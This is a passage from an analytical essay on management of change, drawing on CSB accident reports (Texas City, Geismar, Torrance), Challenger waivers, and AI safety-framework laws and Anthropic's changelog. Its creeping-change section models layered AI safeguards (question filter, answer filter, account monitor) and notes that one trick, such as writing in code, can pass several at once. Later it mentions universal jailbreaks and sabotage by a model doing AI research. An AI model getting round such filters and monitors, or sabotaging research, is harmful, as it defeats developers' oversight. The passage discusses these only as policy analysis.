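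The operators then heated the reactor while adding more ethylene. Kuraray's written procedure limited the pressure to 495 psi when operators did both at once, but the managers' nightly instructions set a target of 595 psi, which in effect changed the procedure. The CSB recommended that staff use the MOC system whenever they want to depart from a written procedure.

The pressure kept rising until a relief valve opened. In less than three minutes, 2,347 pounds of ethylene escaped through a horizontal pipe towards contractors, whose welding probably ignited it. The accident injured 23 people.

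CSB blames the pipe much more than the interlock. If the pipe had pointed upwards and discharged well clear of people, the same sequence of events should not have hurt anyone. A review of the interlock might have prevented this release, but a power cut or a faulty control valve could have opened the relief valve on another day, and the discharge would still have come out of the same pipe. CSB mentions Bhopal in the Kuraray report because the release there also came from an emergency relief system that discharged chemicals where they harmed people, although others often cite Bhopal as a case of safety equipment being out of service.

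Bypassing an interlock contributed more directly to the explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, in 2004. The bypass made it possible to open the bottom valve of a reactor that was full, hot and under pressure. Vinyl chloride poured into the building and exploded, killing five workers.

### Texas City: a procedure nobody followed and trailers nobody counted

On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. According to CSB's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), operators overfilled a 170-foot distillation tower during a start-up. Flammable liquid flowed through the relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, shot out of the top and formed a cloud that ignited.

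BP's Texas City refinery already had a management of change (MOC) policy that went further than OSHA's rule. It covered staffing, organization and occupied buildings, as well as changes to a start-up procedure. The refinery had adopted much of what reformers usually ask for, which makes it an especially useful case for judging MOC.

The start-up procedure was to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet. But in 15 of the 19 start-ups from April 2000 onwards, operators filled it above about 9 feet, the highest level the gauge could measure. They did this because the level swung sharply during start-ups, and a level that was too low could seriously damage the furnace. They were much less aware of the danger of overfilling the tower. About 16 minutes before the explosion, the badly calibrated gauge showed 7.9 feet and falling, while the liquid was actually at 158 feet.

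BP's policy required a review of any change to a start-up procedure, but managers let operators write "N/A" beside any step and use another method. Nobody treated the 18 earlier start-ups as abnormal or investigated them, although the computer had recorded every deviation. This form of normalization of deviance is very hard for MOC to catch. No one had ever proposed a new way of filling the tower, so there was no proposal to review.

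All 15 people who died were in or near trailers used as temporary offices. BP had chosen the spot mainly because it was convenient for contractors working on a unit across the road. The area had held trailers for years, and the refinery had installed utilities for them in 2002.

BP's policy required a review for every trailer. In September 2004 a team filled out the form for a double-wide one. They correctly indicated on a checklist that it would stand within 350 feet of a process unit, so they had to analyse the site using a company workbook. None of them had been trained to use the workbook, so they instead attached a drawing showing the trailer's interior and its distance from a warehouse. People moved in that November, even though the unit's superintendent never approved the change. Two follow-up actions were still open at the time of the explosion.

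In January and February 2005 nine more trailers arrived, and nobody reviewed any of them. The workbook's rule was to treat a group of trailers as one building, so each new trailer's review should have counted the people in all the trailers so far. Since there was only one review, nobody added up how many people were now beside the unit.

Even a proper analysis might have approved the site. The 350-foot distance only triggered further study, and CSB found that both BP's workbook and the industry's guidance underestimated the harm an explosion would do to people in trailers. After the accident, the American Petroleum Institute, which sets industry standards, issued a stricter one. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that it bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas. A ban is sometimes better than another review, because the people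 who want an office nearby don't have to work out the force of an explosion.

The drum that overflowed also shows how people can misuse the exemption for replacements in kind. Company policy required the refinery to convert drums of this kind to safer systems, such as flares, when it made major modifications. In 1997 the refinery replaced the drum and stack but kept the open vent. After the explosion, managers told CSB that the 1997 work had been a replacement in kind and so had not required conversion. CSB found no such exemption in the policy, and no record that anybody had relied on one. If the people responsible had written down in 1997 why they thought conversion was unnecessary, somebody could have corrected them eight years before the accident.

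### Staffing, budgets and the merger

BP merged with Amoco, the refinery's previous owner, in early 1999. That year it cut fixed costs by nearly 25% and combined two control-room jobs into one. A review of that consolidation recommended an extra operator at the control board during start-ups and shutdowns. In 2001, when the same job grew to include a third unit, another review called for two board operators at any planned start-up.

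Managers did not apply this to the section that later exploded. On the day of the accident, one operator was responsible for three units. BP had estimated that running them took about 10.5 hours of a 12-hour shift in normal operation, and he also had to manage the start-up. He had worked 29 days in a row.

BP did not formally review the larger decisions behind these conditions. After the merger it dismantled Amoco's central safety organization and left much of the work to individual parts of the business. Budget cuts delayed a study of the unit's relief system that the refinery should have completed by 1993. In 2004 the refinery's managers decided to rely more on people and less on new equipment, and wrote that staff would have to work within a "shrinking margin for error". Three major accidents killed three people at the refinery that year, and BP's executives still told it to cut capital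 spending by another 25% in 2005.

BP's corporate safety policy required managers to control the risks of organizational change, but they generally didn't follow it. CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if the company had reviewed its changes to personnel, policy and organization. The evidence supports little more than that, because managers failed to act on the good advice from reviews of the control-room job and might have treated a review of the budget the same way. But an executive would at least have had to sign a statement that the refinery could safely absorb another cut, and people tend to read such statements more carefully when they have to sign them.

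### The dispute over organizational change

In 2007 the CSB recommended that OSHA amend its standard to require MOC reviews for organizational changes that may affect process safety. It listed mergers, acquisitions and reorganizations, changes in the number or experience of staff, and policy changes such as budget cuts.

According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013), OSHA replied that no amendment was necessary because paragraph (l) already covers such changes as far as they relate to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities. OSHA promised to explain this to its inspectors in a memorandum to regional administrators. On OSHA's reading, a plant that cuts its night shift from three operators to two would presumably need a review if the cut changed how the remaining two had to run the process.

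In July 2013 CSB judged this response unacceptable. It pointed out that a memorandum is much less permanent than an amendment to the rule. It also worried that OSHA's interpretation might not survive a legal challenge. An employer could argue that the rule had given no fair warning, and a court might then find that OSHA had effectively written a new rule without following the proper process.

CSB has the stronger argument, at least about whether companies have fair warning. A finance director who reads a list of chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures would not guess that it includes next year's budget. But the amendment CSB wants would also be hard to apply. Almost any spending decision at a refinery may affect safety, so companies would need to decide which cuts are large enough to review, and they would have an incentive to set that threshold high.

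As of March 2025, the recommendation's status was "Open – Unacceptable Response", and CSB reported that it was the only one of its 26 Texas City recommendations still open. OSHA could most naturally adopt it in its stalled revision of the standard.

### Catching changes that nobody proposes

Improvised changes are probably the hardest to catch, since often the only people who know about them are busy dealing with the problem that prompted them. One solution is to require a review whenever the process is in a state that no written procedure covers. The crew then has to stop and get help, whether or not they think they are changing anything. At Anacortes, that rule would have applied as soon as the operators found they had no instructions for a partly filled drum.

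The Center for Chemical Process Safety similarly advises putting the process in a safe configuration and involving people with wider expertise, in guidance that CSB quotes in its Kuraray report. CSB found that Kuraray's staff saw the cold reactor as an operating problem rather than a hazard. It had found the same attitude at a DuPont plant a few miles away, where four workers died in 2014 after a release of toxic gas during a troubled start-up. A rule based on the state of the process would not depend on the crew sensing danger, though it assumes that the crew can safely wait.

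Disabled protections are easier to find because someone can check for them. The Center recommends time limits on every bypass, a permit system to ensure that someone restores the device, and a display of all safety systems currently disabled. With such a display, a Kuraray supervisor could have seen that the interlock was off before letting the start-up continue. The display also has to include broken equipment. The drum at Texas City had water sprays to cool hot vapour, but corrosion had impaired them by 2003. No one had switched them off, and they were still out of order when the tower overflowed two years later.

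Changes in policy and staffing leave plenty of records, but usually in offices where few people have heard of management of change (MOC). A 2002 survey cited by the CSB found that only 44% of American chemical processing companies covered organizational change in their MOC programmes. In one respect these changes should be the easiest to review, because a company sets its budget on a known date and knows who approves it, but the effects of a cut are much harder to predict. The 1999 cuts affected the control room in 2005 through six years of decisions by other people, many of whom were only trying to meet targets somebody else had set.

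## How does the procedure fail when the review is carried out?

Two people died at the Williams olefins plant in Geismar, Louisiana, in June 2013 because of a hazard the company had created twelve years earlier by adding valves. In that time, reviewers examined the valves or the equipment around them six times. They recognized the danger in 2006 and again in 2008, but the plant did not fix it.

### Six reviews at Geismar

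The plant makes ethylene and propylene. One of its distillation columns separates propylene from propane. Two reboilers, which are large steel cylinders packed with tubes, heat the column. Hot water runs through the tubes and boils the propane around them. According to CSB's *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), the original 1967 design ran both reboilers at once, with no valves between them and the column. A relief valve on top of the column therefore protected the reboilers too.

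The hot water carried tar, which gradually clogged the tubes, and the plant had to stop the column to clean them. In 2000 managers approved $270,000 for valves on six heat exchangers, including these two, so that one reboiler could run while the other was clean and on standby. But closing the new valves on the propane side of a reboiler also cut that reboiler off from the relief valve. If someone then sent hot water through the tubes, any liquid propane inside the reboiler would expand with no outlet.

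Williams fitted the valves during a shutdown that ended on 20 February 2001. It began the MOC review only on 2 March and approved it on 6 April, more than six weeks after the plant had restarted. By then a reviewer who found a serious problem would have had to argue for stopping a plant that seemed to be running well.

Six departments worked through a checklist, marking each item "yes", "no" or "n/a". One item was whether the valves needed car seals, which lock a valve in position so that nobody moves it without permission. Sealing the valves open would have kept the path to the relief valve clear, but the reviewers answered no. They also judged the existing operating procedures adequate. The only relevant one was a generic start-up procedure, last revised in 1996, for reboilers with the process fluid inside the tubes. In these two reboilers the propane was outside the tubes, so a worker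 who followed the procedure could easily heat a closed vessel. The reviewers also decided the change did not need a full hazard analysis.

The CSB found that the reviewers had concentrated on drawings and inspection schedules for the new valves and had paid little attention to how the valves affected the rest of the process. Checking only the new parts is an easy mistake to make because a change request naturally describes those parts.

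The pre-startup safety review, completed on 1 February, was a form with 21 questions. Managers approved it even though the reviewers had left several of the important questions blank, including whether anyone had done a hazard analysis, whether the operators had been trained, and whether the path to the relief valves was open.

Later that year a team carried out a hazard analysis of the whole area. The team considered what would happen if someone closed the new valves at the wrong time, and predicted only a minor upset. It did notice that the plant's drawings left out the valves, and recommended correcting them.

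The team that did the next analysis, in 2006, found the hazard. It wrote that the reboilers might lack sufficient pressure relief and recommended that the plant consider locking open at least one valve on each. But the contractor who led the sessions wrongly believed that both reboilers ran at the same time. One was in fact idle, so the recommendation meant leaving an unused vessel open to the process and full of propane, which CSB calls unusual. Staff sealed open a valve on the working reboiler only. In January 2010, the company's tracking system listed the recommendation as "Complete". Fitting the seal was itself a change that required an MOC and a pre-startup review. Williams did neither, so it missed the most likely occasion for someone to go and look at both reboilers.

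In 2008 an outside engineer checking the plant's relief valves found the same gap. She emailed a Williams project engineer and described two solutions, car seals or additional relief devices. Williams did not open a new action item because it expected the 2006 plan to deal with the problem. That was a sensible way to avoid duplicate work, but it meant that the response to both warnings depended on one unfinished task.

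The 2011 team trusted the tracking system, and nobody checked the reboilers themselves. The team listed car seals on both reboilers as existing safeguards, rated a dangerous build-up of pressure as "improbable", and recommended adding the seals to the drawing. In May 2012 the employee responsible for engineering records noticed that only the working reboiler was supposed to have a seal, said so in an email, and corrected the drawing with a note. A colleague then marked the recommendation complete, although the idle reboiler was still unprotected.

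By 13 June 2013 that reboiler had been on standby for 16 months. Propane had entered it, perhaps through a leaking valve or one opened by mistake, and it had no pressure gauge to show this. The flow of hot water through the working reboiler was falling. An operations supervisor suspected a blockage and tried to discuss it with the operations manager, who was not available, so he went back to investigate. CSB concluded that he probably opened the hot-water valves on the standby reboiler. About three minutes later it burst at a pressure of at least 674 psi, although it was rated for 300. The explosion and fire killed the supervisor and an operator, and 167 people reported injuries.

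The groups that found the hazard in 2006 and 2008 were both looking specifically at pressure relief. The 2001 reviewers missed it even though their checklist had a prompt about car seals, perhaps because they were completing a form for a change already in service. Six reviews at one plant can't establish that explanation, but it fits the CSB's judgment that the 2001 MOC was an after-the-fact exercise to meet a regulatory requirement.

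Williams has since put a relief valve on each reboiler. Industry guidance cited by CSB assumes that, once installed, a relief valve fails about 1% of the time when needed and a car seal about 10%.

### A reused approval at Torrance

In February 2015, managers at ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, reused a variance that engineers had written for a similar job in 2012. The job was on a unit that turns heavy oil into gasoline with a hot powdered catalyst. The catalyst circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapour and a second vessel supplied with air. Exhaust gas from the second vessel drives a turbine called an expander, then passes through an electrostatic precipitator, which removes dust with charged plates. The plates spark in normal use, so hydrocarbons must never reach them.

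CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes two barriers that kept the sides apart when the unit was on standby. A slide valve beneath the reactor closed, and catalyst piled up on it to form a plug. Steam kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the distillation column beside it, so vapour could not flow back.

In 2012 the expander would not restart, and staff wanted to go inside it. Company rules normally required a solid metal plate in the pipes leading to any equipment that people would enter. Fitting one at the inlet meant removing a section of pipe, which the engineers thought would put workers in more danger. They wrote a variance that allowed a less secure method of isolation.

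The engineers agreed among themselves that the job needed both the steam and the catalyst plug. But the variance required only a closed slide valve and did not mention the catalyst that was supposed to sit on it. It set a minimum steam flow of 2,000 pounds an hour, and nobody calculated whether that was enough. The operators used about 7,000, the plug held, and the work went smoothly.

When the expander failed again in 2015, one manager got five others to approve the old variance individually, without a meeting. CSB found that none of them considered whether the unit was in the same condition as before. CSB's earlier announcement, *US Chemical Safety Board Finds Multiple Safety Deficiencies*, says that ExxonMobil did no MOC review before reusing the variance. With five people approving, each could easily have assumed that one of the others had checked, or that the engineers had done so in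 2012.

The equipment had changed in two important ways. The slide valve had been in service for six years, although the company's document on its wear assumed four or five years between overhauls. The catalyst had worn away about 16 square inches of metal, and the catalyst plug drained through the gap within minutes. A leaking heat exchanger had also let a volatile oil into the distillation column, roughly doubling its pressure. Staff should have cleaned and inspected the exchanger in September 2013, but a valve needed to isolate it would not close, so they left it until the overhaul planned for June 2015. ExxonMobil's studies had predicted that a failure of either part would cause only financial losses.

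On the morning of 18 February, workers could not fit a plate at the expander's outlet because steam was blowing out of the open pipe. The steam meant that there was no plug. One manager's meeting notes include the question "Does the leaking spent slide valve invalidate the Variance?" That was the right question, but the work continued without any analysis that could have answered it.

The shift supervisor had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to 7,500 so that the workers could get near the pipe. The new flow was well above the variance's minimum and close to the flow that had worked in 2012. But the pressure in the column was now too high for that flow to hold back the hydrocarbons, which went through the worn valve to the precipitator and exploded at 8:48. Four contractors sought first aid for injuries suffered while running away, and a large piece of debris landed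 on scaffolding around tanks containing highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

An operator told the CSB that he had questioned the 2,000-pound figure because it seemed much too low. His supervisor replied that "the engineers have looked at it". In this case the written record made the refinery less safe, because the supervisor trusted a number that nobody had analysed over an operator who had good reason to doubt it.

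The CSB recommended that a team with varied expertise, including an experienced operator, review each variance before it goes to managers. It also advised companies to check that the original conditions and assumptions still hold before reusing a variance. That check would be much easier if the variance listed them. If the 2012 document had stated that catalyst must cover the valve and that the column must stay below a given pressure, the managers could have checked both in a few minutes.

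### Waivers before Challenger

NASA's reviews before the 1986 Challenger accident were far more elaborate than anything at Geismar or Torrance. The rubber O-rings that failed sealed the joints between sections of the shuttle's booster rockets. The official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, found that managers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol did not see at first that the joint was faulty, left it unrepaired once they knew, and ended up regarding it as "an acceptable flight risk".

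Before the Challenger accident, NASA followed much of a procedure like this on paper. In December 1982 it classified the O-ring seals in the shuttle's boosters as "Criticality 1", which the Rogers Commission explains as the category for parts that have no backup and whose failure could destroy the shuttle or kill its crew. In July 1985, after engineers found that hot gas had eroded a secondary seal on an earlier flight, NASA issued a launch constraint, which formally bars flights until someone deals with the problem or waives the constraint. Shuttles kept flying under waivers, and at a review shortly before Challenger's last launch, nobody identified any problem with the boosters.

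People still disagree about what this record shows. *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, summarizes the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and did not tell senior officials or act quickly enough. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the O-rings, and managers rejected their calls for a delay. On this account, the procedure was sound, but people did not use it honestly.

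Diane Vaughan, whose study of Challenger gave normalization of deviance its name, began with a similar suspicion. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she explains that she was looking for misconduct, which she defined as breaking a rule. She examined the three most controversial apparent violations in the Commission's report and found, to her surprise, that people had followed NASA's rules in each case. Some Commission members had thought "waiving" a requirement meant casually ignoring it, when a waiver was a formal procedure. She began to suspect that decisions that looked like wrongdoing from outside had been normal within NASA.

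If the Commission is right, stricter enforcement would have helped, as would a rule that sent every waiver to top management. On Vaughan's account, the same people would have approved the same flights even under strict enforcement. Her account seems more worrying for anyone who wants to rely on MOC, because a waiver is very close to a variance, with a reason, an approver and a record. A series of waivers can document a growing tolerance of damage without any reviewer having to ask whether the joint still behaved as its designers had intended.

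The two explanations are compatible, since managers can follow the rules and still keep bad news from their superiors. Either way, investigators were able to reconstruct the drift from the paperwork after seven people had died.

### The arithmetic of creeping change

Creeping change can add up quickly. Suppose an AI developer has three layers of protection against people who try to extract dangerous information from its model. A filter on questions misses 5% of attacks, a filter on answers misses 10%, and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts misses 20%. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get past all three (0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.001).

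Over a year, three teams each ask to loosen one layer, all with decent reasons. Each change doubles the miss rate of that layer.

| Approved change | Attacks that pass all three layers | Compared with the previous state | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | – | – |
| Question filter misses 10%, up from 5% | 0.2% | 2 times | 2 times |
| Answer filter misses 20%, up from 10% | 0.4% | 2 times | 4 times |
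| Account monitor misses 40%, up from 20% | 0.8% | 2 times | 8 times |

The number of successful attacks per 100,000 has risen eightfold, from 100 to 800, although each reviewer approved only a doubling. Percentage points can also mislead reviewers. The first and last changes both double the number of successful attacks, but the first looks much safer because it adds only 5 points to a layer's miss rate, while the last adds 20.

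Smaller steps compound in the same way. Ten successive increases of 10% multiply a risk by 2.59, but a reviewer who sees only the latest request would find a 10% increase each time and might reasonably call it minor.

All of this assumes that the layers fail independently, so that an attack that beats one is no more likely than any other to beat the next. But a single trick, such as writing in code, may defeat several layers at once. In the extreme case, every attack that passes the best layer also passes the other two. The original total would then be 5%, fifty times higher than multiplication gives. Loosening the question filter would raise it to 10%, and the other two changes would make no difference. A developer therefore has to test the layers together, because testing each one separately doesn't show how often they fail on the same attacks.

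At Torrance, the worn slide valve undermined both barriers, the steam and the catalyst plug. It let the catalyst drain away, and it let steam escape through the open pipe, which led the supervisor to turn the steam down. Multiplying the two barriers' failure rates as if they were independent would have made the unit look far safer than it was.

The usual remedy for creeping change is to compare each proposal with the original baseline as well as with the last approved state. Whoever requests the third change in the table would then have to report that it doubles the current risk and brings the total to eight times the level at which people first judged the system safe. A company can also limit the total, for example by requiring senior approval for any risk above twice the baseline. The eighth request in the series of 10% increases would then need that approval, because it would bring the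 total to 2.14 times the baseline.

Reviewing changes together is a second safeguard, because some matter only in combination. ExxonMobil ran the slide valve too long and also put off work on the heat exchanger. Someone who considered both changes and asked how each would affect the unit on standby would have had a fair chance of seeing that the valve supported the plug and that the exchanger affected the pressure the steam had to overcome. The CSB, more cautiously, says that typical hazard analyses could easily miss the exchanger's effect, and that ExxonMobil would have done better to measure the pressure difference directly and shut the unit down if the difference fell too low.

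Both remedies require an accurate record of the starting point. The 2011 team at Geismar reviewed the changes since the last analysis together, as OSHA's five-year cycle requires, but it took them from a database with a false entry. Few plants could quantify every change, but a reviewer can still list in words what has been removed since the baseline. Someone who reads a list of nine removals is unlikely to mistake them for a minor adjustment.

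### How well does MOC work overall?

The evidence for MOC consists largely of cases like these, which are a biased sample because CSB's reports describe only plants where something went wrong. When a manager drops a dangerous change because of a review, there is usually no public report, so accident reports can't show how often this happens.

Counts of OSHA citations would not fill the gap. An inspector can easily establish that a plant has no form, or that it filled one out after the change, but showing that six departments gave the wrong answers takes much longer. Citations also depend on where inspectors go and what employers contest. After the Geismar accident, OSHA proposed a $70,000 fine for a willful violation concerning written operating procedures, and Williams contested it. OSHA eventually reduced the violation to "serious" and the fine to $7,000, and the fines for all the violations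 came to $36,000. Those figures are a poor measure of the quality of the 2001 review.

Studies of incident databases have a different weakness, because the people who classify accidents must decide afterwards whether a change was involved, and they may disagree. The CSB's report on Torrance supports classifying the worn valve as either a maintenance failure or an unreviewed change to the maintenance schedule. The count of accidents involving a change depends on which label a researcher picks.

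Even if every accident in a database were classified correctly, the counts would need to be compared with the number of changes that caused no accident. If a company makes 1,000 changes, reviews 900 carefully and 100 carelessly, and has an accident after 1% of each group, nine of its ten accidents will follow a careful review. Someone could then claim that MOC fails in 90% of accidents, although careful review made no difference to the accident rate. Percentages for the share of accidents caused by poor MOC deserve the same suspicion unless they are reported with the number of changes made.

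A useful study would have people rate the quality of many reviews without knowing the outcomes, then compare what happened after the good and bad reviews. Major accidents are so rare that the study would probably have to count smaller failures, such as leaks or alarms. It would also need thousands of internal records, which companies have little reason to share.

There is also little evidence on what makes a review good. Before the accident, Williams passed each MOC from one reviewer to the next in a folder. Its reviewers now meet as a group. A technical employee told CSB that the group finds more hazards than reviewers working alone, because one person's answer often prompts another's question. Guidance from the Center for Chemical Process Safety also favours team reviews. The employee's claim is plausible, and the five separate approvals at Torrance support it. But he was describing a reform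 at his own plant after a fatal accident, and neither he nor CSB gives a count of hazards found before and after the reform.

The case for MOC therefore rests mainly on how it is supposed to work. Asking someone to look for hazards before a change gives them a chance to find one. Sometimes, as at Anacortes, a single calculation would probably have been enough to find it. That is decent evidence for doing reviews, but it doesn't show how many accidents a typical MOC programme prevents.

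### The charge of form-filling

Many people who have worked under MOC complain that it turns into paperwork. Reviewers learn which answers get a form approved, managers sign because others have signed, and important changes get the same few minutes as trivial ones. CSB warns companies against treating MOC as a "check-the-box exercise". The 2001 forms at Geismar are a good example. They also did some harm, because anyone who looked for proof that Williams had reviewed the valves would have found it.

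One reply from practitioners is to divide changes into tiers, so that small ones get a short review and reviewers have time for the dangerous ones. The review team at Williams can now settle a simple change in its meeting and send a difficult one for a full HAZOP. Tiers reduce the paperwork, but somebody has to choose the tier before anyone has properly looked for hazards. The reviewers in 2001 already had the option of a full analysis and decided that the valves did not need one.

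Another remedy is to audit the quality of reviews. CSB says OSHA's three-yearly audit checks only basic compliance, and it recommended that Williams also have an outside expert assess its MOC and related programmes at least once every three years. CSB suggests reading a large share of the plant's old forms. An outsider would have noticed the blanks on the 2001 pre-startup form in about a minute, though it would have taken somewhat longer to discover that the "yes" answers about procedures were wrong. Such an assessment might well have found the problem at Geismar years before the accident. Because it would cost money and find mostly harmless mistakes, a plant under pressure to cut spending might be tempted to skip it.

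A third measure is to track every follow-up action until it is finished. Williams had a tracking system, but people could close an item just by telling the coordinator that the job was done. The company now links each item to the MOC and pre-startup documents that show the work was reviewed. It also requires a more formal process before managers depart from a hazard team's recommendation. If this rule had existed in 2006, someone would probably have had to explain why only one reboiler was getting a seal.

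Williams also decided to check its drawings against the equipment before each hazard analysis, which would have exposed the false entry that misled the 2011 team. The company had not yet written a procedure for these checks when the CSB published its report.

These replies don't fully answer the complaint, because each adds more records for people to fill in. A plant can avoid some of the burden by relying less on safeguards that need paperwork to keep working. A car seal requires a list of seals, a person to maintain it and an inspection to check it. A relief valve needs maintenance too, but nobody has to remember to leave it open. In 2014 the American Petroleum Institute revised its standard to require a relief device wherever closing an outlet valve could raise the pressure beyond what the design code allows. However, the CSB found that another passage of the same standard still let companies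 rely on procedures.

Measuring performance can also backfire, because a manager who is judged on overdue items has a reason to close them early. CSB criticized Williams for taking three and a half years to close the 2006 recommendation, and suggested that tracking overdue items would have exposed the delay. It probably would have, but the larger problem was that Williams closed the item with half the work remaining. CSB's recommendation to Williams also covers the effectiveness of completed actions, which is harder to measure but more useful. An inspector could pick twenty closed items at random each year and check at the equipment how many are finished.

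## What do AI developers record when they weaken a published safety framework?

California, New York and the European Union have all written rules calling for large AI developers to explain changes to their safety frameworks. None of these rules requires the explanation before the change is made, whereas paragraph (l) does require this of chemical plants.

### What the law requires

SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish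 the new version and "a justification for that modification" on its website within 30 days.

The legislature did not define "material" or say what a justification must contain, so a company could probably comply with two truthful sentences. The company does not have to assess how the change affects risk, name the person who approved it or say how long it will last. The justification clearly covers only one of OSHA's five matters, the technical basis.

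In other respects the Californian duty is stronger than paragraph (l). Anyone can read the justification, whereas OSHA gives the public no access to a plant's reviews. A company may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

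Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, by suing for up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies whether a company fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. A company that expects to miss one of its commitments therefore has a good reason to delete it first, since deleting it requires only a published explanation.

A change to a company's best-known safety policy may not trigger the duty. Anthropic explains in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it handles laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If one of those frameworks satisfies SB 53, Anthropic could perhaps rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without having to justify the change under the Act. A court might disagree, because the Act defines a framework broadly, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing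 catastrophic risks, and the RSP seems to fit that definition too.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for a better record. Companies sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits them to attach a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, the date, and how and why the framework changed. Within five business days of confirming an update, they must give the unredacted text to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. The code has no materiality threshold, so a company cannot avoid the duty by calling a change minor.

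The public may see much less, because the code asks signatories to publish only a summary of their framework, and only where that would help to assess or reduce a serious risk. The code has no fines of its own, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider of general-purpose models under the AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million in California. It is unclear whether the Commission would fine a provider for a changelog with too little detail.

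New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to law firm Wiley's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, written while that version was still pending, describes a duty that matches California's, under which a developer would publish any material modification and its justification within 30 days. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's attorney general would seek these penalties in court, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety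 and Education (RAISE)*.

New York may still end up with the more demanding rule, because the Act lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write regulations. If that power covers framework changes, the office could define "material" or list what a justification must include. One model is Europe's law on chemical sites, which can require an operator to inform the authorities before a major modification.

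### Anthropic's changelog

Anthropic appears to publish the fullest record of changes to a safety framework. Version 3.4 of its policy ends with a changelog that covers all nine versions since September 2023 and gives reasons for many changes. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors. Anthropic promises to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, up to 30 days earlier than California requires.

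The promise, though, is to record the differences between versions, not the reasons for them. Some entries explain much more than others, and the entry for version 2.0, from October 2024, is the most detailed.

The first version of the policy required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous abilities at least every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits in its online update log that it finished one round of tests three days late, and says the delay let its teams improve their methods of elicitation (drawing out the most a model can do). Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months. The stated reason was that the three-month schedule had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well.

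This is a decent technical basis. A rushed test that misses a dangerous ability can be worse than a late one, because people will rely on its result. Anthropic also kept a separate requirement for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with more efficient methods. But a test that was three days late does not obviously justify lengthening the interval by three months. If a dangerous ability is equally likely to emerge at any point between two tests, the longer interval raises the average wait before the next test from a month and a half to three months. Anthropic judged that the late test had posed minimal risk, but published no estimate of the risk from the longer interval.

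The late test was one of four lapses Anthropic found when it reviewed its first year under the policy. It had also replaced some specified test tasks without updating the policy, though the text could be read as requiring an update. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish a required safety margin, a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic responded to the weak elicitation by tracking such gaps, and to the other three lapses by changing the policy.

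Sometimes the rule is the mistake, and Anthropic deserves credit for making these lapses public. But a habit of changing the rule after each departure from it looks much like normalization of deviance, and the published reason for dropping the buffer is weak. Anthropic said the science of testing was not yet mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be, but an engineer who cannot measure a load precisely normally allows a larger margin. Anthropic instead replaced the fixed buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect a model's abilities.

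Version 2.0 made other requirements less specific. Anthropic had treated a certain level of autonomy, roughly a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help, as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 made it a checkpoint for more testing, because Anthropic no longer believed that the level it had first considered justified the stronger safeguards. Anthropic also stopped listing particular safeguards for its next security level and instead described the results they should achieve, much as OSHA did for equipment in 1992. As a result, later readers have fewer specific promises to check.

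### Insiders and the May 2025 revision

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which sets the protections it requires against theft of its more dangerous models' weights. The standard already did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a hostile state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. On its update page, the company called this "a minor revision, amending a footnote".

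In the changelog, Anthropic gives an argument for each of the two dangers the standard was meant to address. In its weapons scenario, large numbers of people use a model without safeguards. The company thinks a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats a model's protections, is more likely to lead to this than theft, and adds that few employees could steal the weights. The other danger comes from models able to do AI research. The main worry there is sabotage by the model itself, which does not depend on anyone stealing it.

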